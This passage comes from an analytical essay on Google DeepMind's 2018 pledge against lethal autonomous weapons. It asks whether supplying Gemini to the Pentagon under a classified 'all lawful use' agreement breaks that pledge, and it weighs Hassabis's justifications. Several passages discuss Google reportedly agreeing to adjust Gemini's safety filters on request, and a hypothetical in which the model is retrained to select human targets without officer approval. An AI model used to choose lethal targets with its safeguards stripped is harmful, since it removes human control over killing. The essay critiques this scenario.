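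The Pentagon can also change the directive, and Trump has ordered it to. If a new version made autonomous weapons easier to approve, the Pentagon could use Gemini in more of them without changing its agreement with Google or asking for Google's consent.

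## What did the 2018 pledge commit its signers to, and does supplying Gemini break it?

The 2018 pledge commits its signers to stay out of lethal autonomous weapons and not to support anyone else's work on them. It leaves them free to do other military work, so supplying Gemini for office work at the Pentagon doesn't break it. The classified agreement comes close to supporting work on these weapons, because Google now supplies a customer that refuses to rule them out, and Google has reportedly agreed to adjust the model's safeguards on request. Nobody has shown that Gemini has been used in such a weapon. Google DeepMind would probably break the pledge if it adapted Gemini for such a weapon, or kept supplying the model after learning of one.

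### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute launched the pledge on 18 July 2018 at a large international AI conference in Stockholm. By then, more than 160 companies and organizations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed it, according to the institute's launch statement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The pledge is still open, and its web page, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute, 2018), now shows 5,218 signatures.

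Some of the signers had also signed earlier open letters. The Next Web's *DeepMind, Skype, and Tesla founders pledge never to build killer robots* (2018) noted that this was the first time they had individually promised not to develop autonomous weapons.

DeepMind signed the pledge as an organization and appears first in the Future of Life Institute's official list of signers. Neither Google nor Alphabet is among the organizations listed, so the rest of the company did not make this promise.

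But many people at Google signed as individuals. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman head the list, with Jeff Dean, who then led Google's research and machine intelligence work, just below them. Other signers include Jay Yagnik, a vice president at Google AI, Vincent Vanhoucke, who directed robotics at Google Brain, and Raia Hadsell, then a research scientist at DeepMind and later a vice president there. Dozens of less senior engineers and researchers signed too. Anca Dragan and Zoubin Ghahramani signed as professors at Berkeley and Cambridge, and both later joined Google.

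### What the text promises

The signers promise to "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons. The promise covers four activities: developing, making, trading and using them.

"Participate" covers a lab that joins a project to build such a weapon. "Support" must cover something more, or the word would be redundant, so a signer can also break the pledge by helping from outside the project. The pledge doesn't define "support", so it's unclear how much help would break it and whether the helper has to intend the result.

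Of the four activities, development and use matter most for Gemini, because a model can help an engineer design a weapon or help run one. Google doesn't manufacture weapons, and selling a language model isn't trading in weapons in any ordinary sense.

The pledge describes the weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Conn's launch statement describes them more precisely, as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without anyone making the final decision to authorize lethal force. It excludes drones under human control and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons.

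This definition probably covers a supervised weapon that attacks unless its operator stops it, because an operator who does nothing hasn't authorized the attack. It also seems to cover a weapon that picks which people to kill after a commander has thought carefully and launched it, because the signers agreed that nobody should delegate that decision to a machine. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" may allow such a weapon, so a weapon could pass every Pentagon review and still be one that DeepMind promised to stay away from.

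The pledge allows other military work. The clearest evidence is the academics' letter against Project Maven, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) published. The academics asked Google to give up military technology and separately asked it for a pledge on autonomous weapons, in almost the same words as the one DeepMind signed. They wouldn't have needed to ask for both if that pledge had meant giving up military technology.

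### No end date and no enforcer

The voluntary pledge has no expiry date, but an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons would arguably make it redundant. The pledge calls for international norms and laws against such weapons, then states: "These currently being absent, we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard." No ban is in place. The pledge page lists 30 countries that have endorsed one, but the United States and Britain aren't among them.

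It isn't obvious who could release the signers from the pledge early. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, but this pledge could have been made to the other signers, the governments it addresses, or the public.

The answer depends partly on why promises bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the theories into four main types. One holds that people have the power to bind themselves by promising. The others base the obligation on a social convention, the expectations a promise creates, or a joint commitment. If promises bind as joint commitments, DeepMind might need the agreement of thousands of fellow signers to withdraw. If expectations matter most, it owes something to anyone who relied on the pledge, such as a researcher who turned down another job because DeepMind had signed.

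Some promises may not allow release. The philosopher Pruss (2015) gives the example of a manager who promises to fire an employee for being late to another important meeting. The promise would be pointless if the employee could release the manager from it after turning up late. A pledge against autonomous weapons is similar, since it has to bind its signers even when a government offers them money or threatens them.

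A signer might also argue that the world has changed since 2018. The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, found it hard to decide how far a promise binds when circumstances have changed greatly and the other side won't release the promiser. Some people would say that it always binds, and others that a considerable change cancels it. But the obvious change to cite is military competition, and the signers knew about that, because they gave the danger of an arms race as a reason for signing.

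Nobody enforces the pledge, which sets up no inspections, no complaints procedure and no way to expel a signer. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who signed, expected public shame to enforce it. He pointed out that American companies had stopped making landmines even though the United States never signed the treaty against them, according to Common Dreams' *World's Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Pledge Aimed at Averting 'Dystopian Future'* (2018). That precedent is encouraging, but landmines are an easier case because the companies that make them know they are doing so. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to a classified network may never learn what it helped to build.

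Shame also works only if someone criticizes signers who break the pledge, and the Future of Life Institute, which organized it, doesn't seem to have said publicly whether Google has broken it. In 2018 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, praised the signers for "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect". By 27 February 2026, after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, he was arguing that safety shouldn't depend on a company's internal policy and that lawmakers should write the limits into law, according to a summary on the institute's website. Two months later, when Google signed its own deal, Axios reported that Hamza Chaudhry of the institute was pushing for more transparency. The institute appears to have less faith in voluntary promises, including pledges like its own, than it did in 2018.

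### Whether the merged unit inherited DeepMind's signature

The unit formed in 2023 did not sign the pledge, although the official list includes the name "Google DeepMind". Conn's statement already used that name for DeepMind in July 2018, almost five years before the merger.

The pledge isn't a contract and created no legal duty that could pass to the merged lab. Whether the promise carried over depends on what people can fairly expect of that lab.

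There is a decent argument that they can't expect much, because nobody should assume that the merged lab kept DeepMind's commitment. Google Brain didn't sign the pledge as an organization, and most of its staff had no say in DeepMind's decision.

But if the new place keeps the vegetarian restaurant's name and chef, and leaves the old sign in the window, customers can reasonably expect vegetarian food until someone tells them otherwise. Google DeepMind kept DeepMind's name and chief executive, and in August 2026 its website still listed weapons among the things it won't pursue. Leading figures on the Google side, such as Dean and Vanhoucke, had also signed the pledge, so they already knew about it. If the merged unit didn't want the commitment, it could have asked the institute to remove its name or announced that the pledge had lapsed, but it doesn't seem to have done either.

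The merged unit probably inherited the promise. This matters more now that Hassabis has moved from chief executive to chair, because an organization's promise would mean little if it ended whenever its leader changed jobs.

The promise Google DeepMind inherited still covers only Google DeepMind, and Google Cloud, which sells Gemini, never signed it. This gives Google DeepMind a limited defense. If supplying Gemini to the Pentagon counts as support, Google DeepMind provides much of that support by training each new version, regardless of who signs the sales contract.

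### Whether a personal signature binds someone whose employer makes the sale

A personal signature covers the signer's own actions. It doesn't make Hadsell or Legg answerable for everything Google does, and it doesn't directly require anyone to resign. This is difficult to apply at Google because some jobs there help supply Gemini to the Pentagon and others don't.

Philosophers' distinctions about complicity are useful here. *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (Mellema 2016) argues that an accomplice must do something that contributes to the wrong. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarizes a scale with four groups, in order: people who associate with a wrong or condone it without causing any of it, people who contribute without knowing or without a choice, people who contribute and deserve blame, and people who carry out the wrong together.

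A signer who studies protein structures at Google DeepMind would be in the first group at most, while one who trains Gemini contributes to whatever customers do with it. Hassabis ran the lab when Google signed the classified agreement, so he had more influence than nearly any other signer. He still has some influence, since he will work with Pichai on strategic and global AI questions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

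Lawson (2013) argues that individuals are blameworthy for collective harms insofar as they knowingly take part in them, even if none of them is guilty of the whole wrong. On this view, an engineer can't excuse her part in Gemini by saying it would exist without her, even though that is true of almost everyone on a team of that size. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) applies a similar idea to technology companies, arguing that an engineer has a personal responsibility to resist or blow the whistle if her company's algorithm helps an army target civilians. She has that responsibility whether or not she signed a pledge.

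Both arguments start from a harm that is happening or has already happened. There is no documented harm yet involving Gemini and autonomous weapons, so a signer at Google could consistently accept both arguments and say they don't yet apply to her.

In February 2026, hours after Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline, Jeff Dean shared the pledge again and backed a limit on autonomous weapons, according to Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed*. At least one of Google's most senior signers therefore still treated it as a commitment two months before the classified deal.

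The same question applies to signers at other companies. Elon Musk signed the pledge, and SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, is one of the eight suppliers to the Pentagon's classified networks. Microsoft, which Suleyman, another signer, joined in 2024, is also one of the eight.

### Four uses of Gemini

The table compares how the two promises and the classified agreement apply to four uses. The 2014 column assumes that Gemini counts as DeepMind's technology and that the ban covered customers as well as Google.

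| Use of Gemini | 2014 condition | 2018 pledge | Classified agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drafts a memo about fuel deliveries | Breach | No breach | Allowed |
| It ranks possible targets, and an officer approves each strike | Breach | Probably no breach | Allowed |
| A contractor uses it to write software for a drone that picks which people to attack | Breach | Breach on the broad reading of "support" | Discouraged, but probably not prohibited |
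| It decides which people to attack, with no human decision | Breach | Breach on the broad reading, and on the narrow one if Google knowingly helps | Discouraged, but probably not prohibited |

**The memo** is easy. The pledge has nothing to do with fuel.

The ranked targets fall outside the pledge because the officer makes the final decision. Some signers wanted to go further than the text required. Lucy Suchman, a professor at Lancaster University, told reporters in 2018 that as a developer she would track later uses of her technology and speak out against using it to automate target recognition. She would also refuse to advise on, or directly help with, putting it into an autonomous weapon. Her commitment to track uses and speak out would apply here, but Google would find it very hard to keep because it can't track what happens on an air-gapped network.

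This case could also change gradually, even if the software stays the same. If the officer approves every name on the list for months without looking into any of them, it becomes doubtful that he is deciding anything.

**The contractor's drone** is the hardest case. An engineer might ask Gemini for code that recognizes soldiers in thermal images, paste in any errors, and repeat this until the program works. The finished software then runs on the drone without Gemini. The contractor has clearly developed a lethal autonomous weapon with Gemini's help, but the two readings below differ on whether Google supported the project.

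The terms that apply to the contractor also depend on how it got access. The classified agreement is between Google and the Pentagon. A contractor with its own Google Cloud account would be under Google's ordinary customer terms, which seem to forbid only unlawful violence.

In the last case, Gemini is part of the weapon. It might run in a command post and radio its choices to armed drones. The signers had this kind of weapon in mind, yet the classified agreement probably doesn't forbid it. When the deal became public, two legal experts, Charlie Bullock and Amos Toh, pointed to the same loose wording, "should not" and "appropriate human oversight", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

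The Pentagon therefore decides whether to use Gemini in the weapons described in the pledge, and Google can't guarantee that it won't.

### The narrow reading of "support"

On the narrow reading, a company supports a weapon when it does something for that weapon in particular, such as designing a component, adapting a product or sending engineers to help. Selling a general product to a customer who might misuse it doesn't count as support, even if the contract doesn't forbid the misuse.

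This reading fits ordinary usage. A power company doesn't support the development of lethal autonomous weapons just because a drone factory is on its grid. These weapons also depend on many civilian suppliers. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) describes them as relying on both civilian and military infrastructure and a mix of supply chains. If every supplier counted as supporting the weapons, so would the makers of a drone's batteries and the volunteers who maintain the open-source software it runs on.

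The pledge's history also supports a narrow reading. Its organizers excluded human-controlled drones, and a signer could work with armies. If selling a useful general tool to any army that wants autonomous weapons counted as support, a signer could sell almost nothing to the Pentagon, not even spreadsheet software. The pledge would then be much like the 2014 condition, the ban on all military use that DeepMind's founders had negotiated. The founders knew what such a ban looked like, and the pledge was narrower.

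The other signers include the chief executive of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, and a software engineer who listed the US government as his employer. These two presumably didn't think they were promising to cut off every armed customer.

AI companies seem to draw the line in a similar place. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews with people at commercial AI firms, who distinguished technology with both civilian and military uses from technology specifically intended for combat. None of them called the ethics of military AI an absolute deal breaker, though one also worried about indirect lethal uses, such as a computer vision model used for intelligence. The interviews are evidence of how the industry thinks, but firms that want to sell to the Pentagon have an interest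 in drawing the line there.

Google has acted as if it accepts the narrow reading. It signed the classified deal, but it had already left the drone swarm contest. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* noted that this wasn't the limit Google's employees had asked for. Still, Google gave up a chance at more Pentagon money to keep to it.

If this reading is right, Google DeepMind has kept the pledge. Gemini is a general-purpose product, no public evidence connects it to a lethal autonomous weapon, and the contract at least discourages that use.

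### The broad reading, and Turner's case for it

On the broad reading, a company supports these weapons when it knowingly supplies a military that wants them and gives up its right to refuse. Turner, the former Google DeepMind researcher, argues for this reading. He thinks the 2025 rewrite of Google's AI Principles and the Pentagon contract both appear to violate the pledge, and that the pledge required Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed the contract.

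Whether supplying Gemini breaks the pledge depends a lot on what Google knew. The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic showed that it clearly wants to keep autonomous weapons as an option. Google watched that fight and then accepted terms that don't let it refuse such use, so the missing restriction is more than an oversight.

This makes the power company look like a poor comparison. A power company doesn't discuss with a drone factory whether the factory may build autonomous weapons, give way, and then promise to change what it supplies on request.

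Philosophical work on complicity also favors a broad meaning of "support". In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that a person can be complicit in someone else's wrongdoing without joining in. Knowingly contributing to it can be enough, as in their discussion of help for a war from outside the alliance fighting it. The distinction between joining in and contributing closely matches the pledge's two verbs, "participate in" and "support".

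The contributor also doesn't need to be certain. Lepora and Goodin require at least that she knew, or could and should have known, that she might be contributing to a wrong. This weakens the defense that Google can't see what happens on classified networks, because Google knew that before it signed.

The broad reading also fits the signers' reasons for the pledge. They objected to machines making life-and-death decisions "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". The classified agreement makes it easier for nobody to be held responsible. If Gemini picked the wrong person as a target, Google could cite its warning against such use, and the Pentagon could reply that Google had agreed to any lawful use.

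One objection is that Turner's argument would also count against selling word processors to the Pentagon, which uses them and wanted autonomous weapons before April 2026. The customer wanting the weapon can't be enough on its own, but the kind of product matters too. A general-purpose AI model can do a lot of the skilled work that goes into an autonomous weapon, and might even make the decision to attack, while a word processor can't recognize a soldier or write the software that does.

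A more serious objection is that what the pledge forbids may not have happened yet. Suppose a man promises not to help his brother drive drunk, then lends him a car for a year with a note telling him not to drive it drunk. If the brother never does, the man hasn't helped him drive drunk. The man shouldn't have risked breaking his promise, but he hasn't clearly broken it.

### Where the line probably falls

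A better reading of "support" probably falls between the narrow and broad ones. On this reading, a signer supports a lethal autonomous weapon when it knowingly contributes to one, even with a general product and even if it would rather the customer did something else. The narrow reading covers only work on a particular weapon, which makes "support" very hard to tell apart from "participate", while the broad reading treats the risk of contributing as a contribution.

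Lepora and Goodin's way of grading complicity shows why the cases differ so much. It considers how much the help contributed and whether the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A helper who bears no responsibility scores zero. Google bears some, because it could foresee the use, but there's no sign that it shares the purpose. The public record shows no contribution so far. If a contractor used Gemini to write targeting software, the contribution would depend on how much of the work Gemini did. If Gemini chose the targets, the contribution would be enormous.

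A company might answer that it can't be responsible for something it can neither foresee nor stop. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses this problem for makers of AI hacking tools. Ordinarily, a toolmaker is to blame only if it could reasonably foresee the consequences and had enough power to prevent them. The paper contrasts this with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's stricter view, which by default assigns full responsibility to everyone whose actions contributed to the outcome, whatever they intended.

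Google can be faulted even under a less strict standard than Floridi's. It has little power over Gemini once the model is on an air-gapped network, but when it signed the contract it could still have insisted on a ban or refused the deal. Someone who gives up the power to prevent a harm they can foresee is still responsible for it.

Google's reported duty to adjust safety filters seems the most likely source of a clear breach. Suppose a weapon runs on Gemini, the model keeps refusing to choose human targets without an officer's approval, and the Pentagon asks Google to fix this. Google would then know what the model was for. If engineers at Google DeepMind retrained Gemini to comply, they would be working on that particular weapon, which would break the pledge even on the narrow reading. Nobody has reported such a request, but one about classified work might never become public.

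### Breaking the pledge for a good reason

Some signers may think they do more good by staying at Google than by leaving, because they can argue for limits from inside. Philosophers mostly accept that this kind of reason can count. Liberman (2020) notes that a more important duty can override the obligation a promise creates. Lepora and Goodin likewise allow that contributing to a wrong might be right if it's the only way to achieve some greater good.

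Turner isn't persuaded. He argues that a pledge is supposed to bind people when it is hard to keep, and that signers who ignore it under pressure teach governments to take their next commitment less seriously. He also asks what influence from the inside has achieved, since the contract reportedly contains no binding limit on autonomous weapons. That's a fair question, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because nobody outside knows what the contract would have contained without the signers, and Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse.

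A signer who relies on this defense gives up the claim that supplying Gemini is consistent with the pledge. He admits that he broke a promise, or came close, but says he was right to. Turner thinks signers have three honest options: explain how staying fits the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. He leaves out this fourth option, which is to say openly that the pledge still binds but something else mattered more. It would need a public explanation too. One view described in *Promising* (Scanlon 1998) is that breaking a promise directly wrongs the people whose expectations it disappoints. For this pledge, those people include everyone who signed because DeepMind did.

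## How have Google DeepMind's leaders justified the change?

Hassabis has done nearly all of the public explaining. He argues that democracies need help in a more dangerous world, that capable AI models are now easy to get elsewhere, and that Google still takes on work only if the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. These are decent reasons for some military work, including work that the 2014 condition ruled out, but much weaker reasons for the classified agreement, because Google accepted uses there that it can't foresee or observe. His claim that Google's principles haven't changed is wrong, and he co-signed the post announcing the change.

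### What they said, and when

The earliest of these assurances was Ibrahim's June 2024 promise to staff about weaponry and mass surveillance. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said at the same meeting that she was proud of Google's record on safe and responsible AI, and that this was why she had joined and stayed. Her promise resembled two exclusions then in Google's AI Principles, so she was probably describing company policy, not making a new commitment. Google deleted both exclusions eight months later, and it's unclear whether anyone told the staff what that meant for her promise.

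Hassabis defended the deletion within days, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he told Axios. He said the technology and the geopolitics had changed. He was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to think through the "tricky tradeoffs".

He gave Perrigo a fuller justification that April, when TIME put him on its annual list of influential people. He denied that he had compromised on the 2014 condition and said that the world had become "a much more dangerous place", that "nothing's changed about our principles", and that Google had a moral duty to help with some kinds of defense.

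Staff raised the subject again at a Google DeepMind town hall in January 2026. Telecomlive's *Google sent ‘clear message’ to employees worried about Pentagon deals* reports that they asked how partnerships with the Pentagon and the robot maker Boston Dynamics fitted the company's AI policies. Tom Lue, the lab's vice president of global affairs, replied that Google had a "robust process" for reviewing uses and reminded them that it had updated its principles. Business Insider obtained a recording and reported on the meeting on 20 March. Outlets that relayed its story disagree on who said Google was "leaning more" into national security work. TechSpot attributes the phrase to Lue, and Claw Times to Hassabis. Both report that Hassabis said he was comfortable with Google's position. Claw Times also quotes him as saying it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments".

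Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that senior managers kept telling him privately in March not to worry, because the leadership cared about these issues too and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. Google signed one on 27 April. He doesn't name the managers, who may have known little about the negotiations.

After that, Google left most of the public defense to its spokespeople. According to Turner, the company never announced the deal internally, and managers reassured staff that the Pentagon was only getting API access to commercial models. He thinks that was misleading. People usually take API access to mean sending requests to the supplier, which can check them, but he guesses that the military runs Gemini on its own isolated servers.

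Hassabis came closest to a general explanation in a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June. He said AI companies face a "prisoners' dilemma", in which a company that takes more time to make something safer falls behind one that doesn't. He wanted some form of government involvement to fix this. But he was talking about the race to release models, and he doesn't appear to have applied the point to the Pentagon.

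The other leaders have said less. Pichai and Legg don't seem to have defended the classified agreement in their own names, and Suleyman, now at Microsoft, doesn't seem to have commented publicly on what became of the ban he helped negotiate. In March 2026, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. When he left in August, he talked about the fun and freedom of a startup rather than defense contracts.

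### Helping democracies in a dangerous world

Hassabis told Axios that "Western democratic values are under threat", and he told Perrigo that nobody could take it for granted that those values would win out. If he's right, an elected government might have to defend an ally with worse software than the attacker has because the best AI companies refused to help. It is also somewhat odd for a company to overrule a government on defense, since voters can't remove Google's managers as they can a government.

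Turner grants all of this for the sake of argument, even the assumption that authoritarian states will win unless the United States adopts autonomous weapons. He still thinks Google could have supplied AI for uses that protect democracies and declined the rest. Hassabis's argument only addresses which customers to serve, so Google also needs a way to decide which uses to allow. Turner drafted rules for this that would have allowed missile defense, logistics and the analysis of people already under investigation, and would have required appropriate human control over each attack.

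One reply is that the Pentagon would never have accepted such rules, and Turner agrees. If so, Google could either supply Gemini for classified work on the Pentagon's terms or stay out. But OpenAI and SpaceX were supplying models to the same networks, so American forces would have had AI without Google. To justify this contract by the needs of democracy, Hassabis would have to show that Gemini adds something important that the other models don't.

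His argument is also hard to reconcile with the contract's term on domestic mass surveillance, where Google reportedly accepted "should not" instead of a firm ban. Mass surveillance of a country's own citizens is a familiar way for a democracy to stop being democratic, so a company that signed out of concern for democratic values had an especially good reason to insist on a firm ban.

### Capable models are everywhere

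When Google wrote its 2018 principles, few companies had powerful AI. By 2025, Hassabis told Axios, there were "tons of models", Chinese and Western, open and proprietary, and much of the technology was "commoditized". He also told Perrigo that once a developer releases a model openly, anyone in the world can use it for anything. The Pentagon could download such a model and run it on its own machines, whatever Google wanted. On this view, refusing to sell would lose Google a customer and barely affect the military.

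In August 2026, the head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026).

The Pentagon doesn't treat models as interchangeable, though. Hegseth threatened to use emergency powers to get Claude without Anthropic's limits, which he would have had little reason to do if another model would have served as well. Along with the model, Google supplies secure hardware and new versions, and it has reportedly agreed to adjust the filters on request. A customer who downloads an open model has to arrange all of this without Google.

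Hassabis seems to believe that withholding AI can make a difference. In the interview with Perrigo, he named misuse by "bad actors" as one of his two main worries and said he wanted to find ways to restrict their access. Restricting access only makes sense if the best models are still hard to replace, which he conceded when he said that open models were "maybe not quite as good" as the top proprietary ones.

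This argument also undercuts the previous one. If Gemini is a commodity, democracies don't need to get it from Google, and if they do need Google, its refusal or insistence on conditions would make a difference.

### Cyber defense and biosecurity

Hassabis partly avoids this problem by separating general-purpose models, which he treats as the commodity, from bespoke work. He told Perrigo that the company's bespoke work would concentrate on what it is "uniquely suited to", such as cyber defense and biosecurity. He thinks Google has "a moral duty" to help in these areas because it is the best in the world at them. He told Axios that research might speed up defenses ahead of attacks.

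This is probably Hassabis's best argument. Suppose Google builds a tool that finds a hole in a hospital's software before criminals do. Patients benefit whether or not they approve of the Pentagon. The same tool would also help someone who wanted to break into the hospital, and Hassabis recognizes this kind of risk. He pointed out to Perrigo that systems for finding cures could also find toxins. That risk calls for care, but it hardly justifies leaving hospitals undefended.

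By Google's own description, its classified agreement with the Pentagon isn't the kind of work that Hassabis called a moral duty. Bloomberg paraphrased a spokesperson as saying that giving the Pentagon access to Google's models "stops short of developing bespoke models". To defend the agreement, Hassabis has to return to the claim that models are widely available.

Around the time Hassabis and Lue were telling staff about cybersecurity and biosecurity, Google submitted a proposal for another kind of custom military work, controlling swarms of drones.

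### Internal review and the drone contest

Google's leaders often answer concerns about particular uses by pointing to internal review. Hassabis mentioned review committees in 2025, and Lue mentioned a review process in January 2026. In October, as more researchers left, Google was still citing its oversight of public-sector work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Outsiders can rarely see this review, but they know a fair amount about how Google left the drone swarm contest.

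The Pentagon wanted voice control for drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). A commander would say "left", and software would turn the word into instructions for the drones. The contest was to run in stages over six months, and the later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for "launch to termination", according to the full article, which UAS Vision reposted. Google's proposal was among those the Pentagon selected, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government that it was dropping out.

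Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Several Google workers on the project were disappointed, so interest in it evidently hadn't faded on its own. The review took place a year after Google deleted its ban on weapons. If the review caused the withdrawal, Google's reviewers can still turn down weapons work without a written rule requiring it. This is evidence for Hassabis's position. Turner acknowledges it, writing that Google apparently has an ethics review "with teeth that bite", at least sometimes.

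Bloomberg reported that the withdrawal came after the review, but not that the review caused it. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company wanted to stay focused on work where its models are most effective, and didn't address questions about an ethics review. If ethics was the reason, Google chose not to say so, and managers considering the next contest have no public precedent to follow or to justify departing from.

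Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic entered the same contest during its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had decided that its proposal didn't cross its own red lines, but the Pentagon didn't select it. Google therefore withdrew from a project that the company with the firmest published limits was willing to do, which makes Google's decision harder to interpret. Perhaps reviewers without fixed limits sometimes refuse more than such limits would require, or perhaps Google left for some other reason.

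Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* concluded that Google will sell the military access to Gemini but won't build technology for autonomous weapons. Google hasn't promised in writing to keep refusing such work, so its refusal isn't a policy.

The reviewers could also assess the contest because its organizers had described what they wanted the software to do. The classified agreement doesn't describe the intended use beyond requiring that its purpose be lawful and governmental.

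### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Lue told staff in January that the "north star" for Google's analysis was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks. Hassabis claims that this was always the fundamental principle. His claim has some merit, since the 2018 AI Principles included such a test. One could read their bans on weapons and some surveillance as the result of Google applying the test in advance and deciding that the harm was too great. On that reading, Google kept the same values in 2025 and dropped a few outdated conclusions.

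But a company that concludes that weapons fail its test, and later deletes that conclusion, has changed its mind about weapons. Hassabis nearly said so when he told Perrigo that Google had updated things to account for geopolitical uncertainty, just before he said that nothing had changed. Turner argues that removing the prohibitions changed the principles, and he's right if "principles" means the published text. Hassabis's earlier statement to Axios, that Google's "values" and "intent" hadn't changed, is easier to defend, mostly because nobody can check it.

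The word "always" is also wrong about DeepMind. The 2014 condition, which Hassabis negotiated, was reportedly a ban on military projects, with no exception for those that would do more good than harm.

Turner also complains that a weighing test isn't a principle. He writes that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and that nobody can violate a rule of "I'll decide when I see it". This goes a little too far, because Google would violate its test if it approved a project that its own reviewers expected to do more harm than good.

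Two honest people can also apply the test and get opposite answers. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who weighed much the same things as Hassabis, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 because of its military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she told colleagues she no longer believed the lab's technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

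### Weighing uses that nobody knows yet

It's unclear what Google weighed when it signed the classified agreement, since it didn't know what the Pentagon would do with Gemini.

Google could have weighed the deal as a whole, as companies often do. A carmaker doesn't know which of its customers will drive drunk, but it can estimate how many will, and it still sells cars. Google might similarly have guessed that nearly all classified use would be summaries, translation and planning.

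Google, though, had little data on classified use comparable to the carmaker's decades of accident statistics, and it can't collect much from isolated machines.

The average use is also a poor guide when a few uses do most of the damage. If the Pentagon sent Gemini ten million classified prompts a year and 99.9% were harmless, 10,000 would not be. If a few dozen of those led to strikes on the wrong building, the harm could easily outweigh all the hours saved on memos. At 99.99%, only 1,000 prompts would be harmful. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit could depend on which figure is right, and Google has no good way to tell.

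Platformer points out that the word "lawful" rules out few uses, because so little federal law covers military AI. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argues that contract negotiations, rather than legislatures or international forums, now settle whether AI may target or kill without human oversight. If so, the time before signing was one of the few chances anyone outside the government had to weigh these uses.

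Turner expects that reviewers won't get a second chance. He writes that the government won't tell Google when it has used Gemini to help bomb people, so ethically minded managers won't hear anything that might make them uncomfortable. He adds that Anthropic's chief executive still doesn't know what role, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

To get around this, his draft rules said that if a government demanded an "all lawful use" clause, the company would ask for the legal memos showing why the intended uses were lawful, then judge each use separately. The Pentagon would very likely have said no. But if the bar is as high as Hassabis claims, a company that can't get the information to apply its test should probably treat the test as failed. Hassabis takes roughly this view of the dangers of AGI. He told Perrigo that because those risks are unknown, researchers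 should measure and deal with them ahead of time.

### A seat at the table

Some critics want firmer rules, but Hassabis has lost faith in rules. He explained why to his biographer, Mallaby (2026), in a passage of *The Infinity Machine* that Turner quotes at length. During the talks with Google, Hassabis had wanted to guarantee safety in a "trustless" way, meaning one that wouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill. He came to think that this was very difficult in practice. He said that in a real crisis a governance board would probably fail to do "the right thing", and that people who draw up a safety charter years in advance will probably put the lines in the wrong places.

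So he decided to work more closely with Google and earn its trust, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up and could help decide it. He described the change as growing up and moving from idealist to realist, "but hopefully still with your values".

DeepMind's history gives Hassabis some support. The ethics board met once, with no reported results, and the old weapons clause was badly suited to a general-purpose model. Good relations with Google's executives seem to have worked better in at least one case. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that keeping AlphaFold's predicted protein structures proprietary would have been hugely valuable, but that persuading the executives to give them away was "an easy discussion".

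No government was threatening Google over AlphaFold, however. Turner argues that a person with a seat at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives. Such a person owns shares, is friends with colleagues, and identifies with the company. Turner also notes that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Pichai had refused him a formal structure. That timing doesn't make his view wrong, since people do learn from losing, but it was a convenient view for him to adopt. According to Turner, Google DeepMind research scientist Andreas Kirsch independently reached the same conclusion about having a seat at the table in his essay "Trust is not Governance".

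Hassabis may have prevented a worse classified agreement, and may even have prompted the withdrawal from the drone contest. But he tries to influence such decisions in private, so outsiders can't tell whether he succeeds.

He also had options between relying on personal trust and giving a board a veto. Turner's draft proposed an advisory review body of seven senior staff, two of them from Google Cloud. Managers could overrule it, but all of Google's AI employees would learn of this in a yearly report. In April 2026 Turner sent the draft to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. Turner never received their evaluation, and Google signed the deal before the end of the month.

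Hassabis's kind of influence is also hard to pass on. Even before he gave up running the lab in August, Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from him, an engineer there told Nolan. A Google spokesperson said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Even if it does, Hassabis can't hand Kavukcuoglu the trust he personally built with Google's executives. A binding limit in the Pentagon contract would still apply no matter who ran the lab.

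### Money and political pressure

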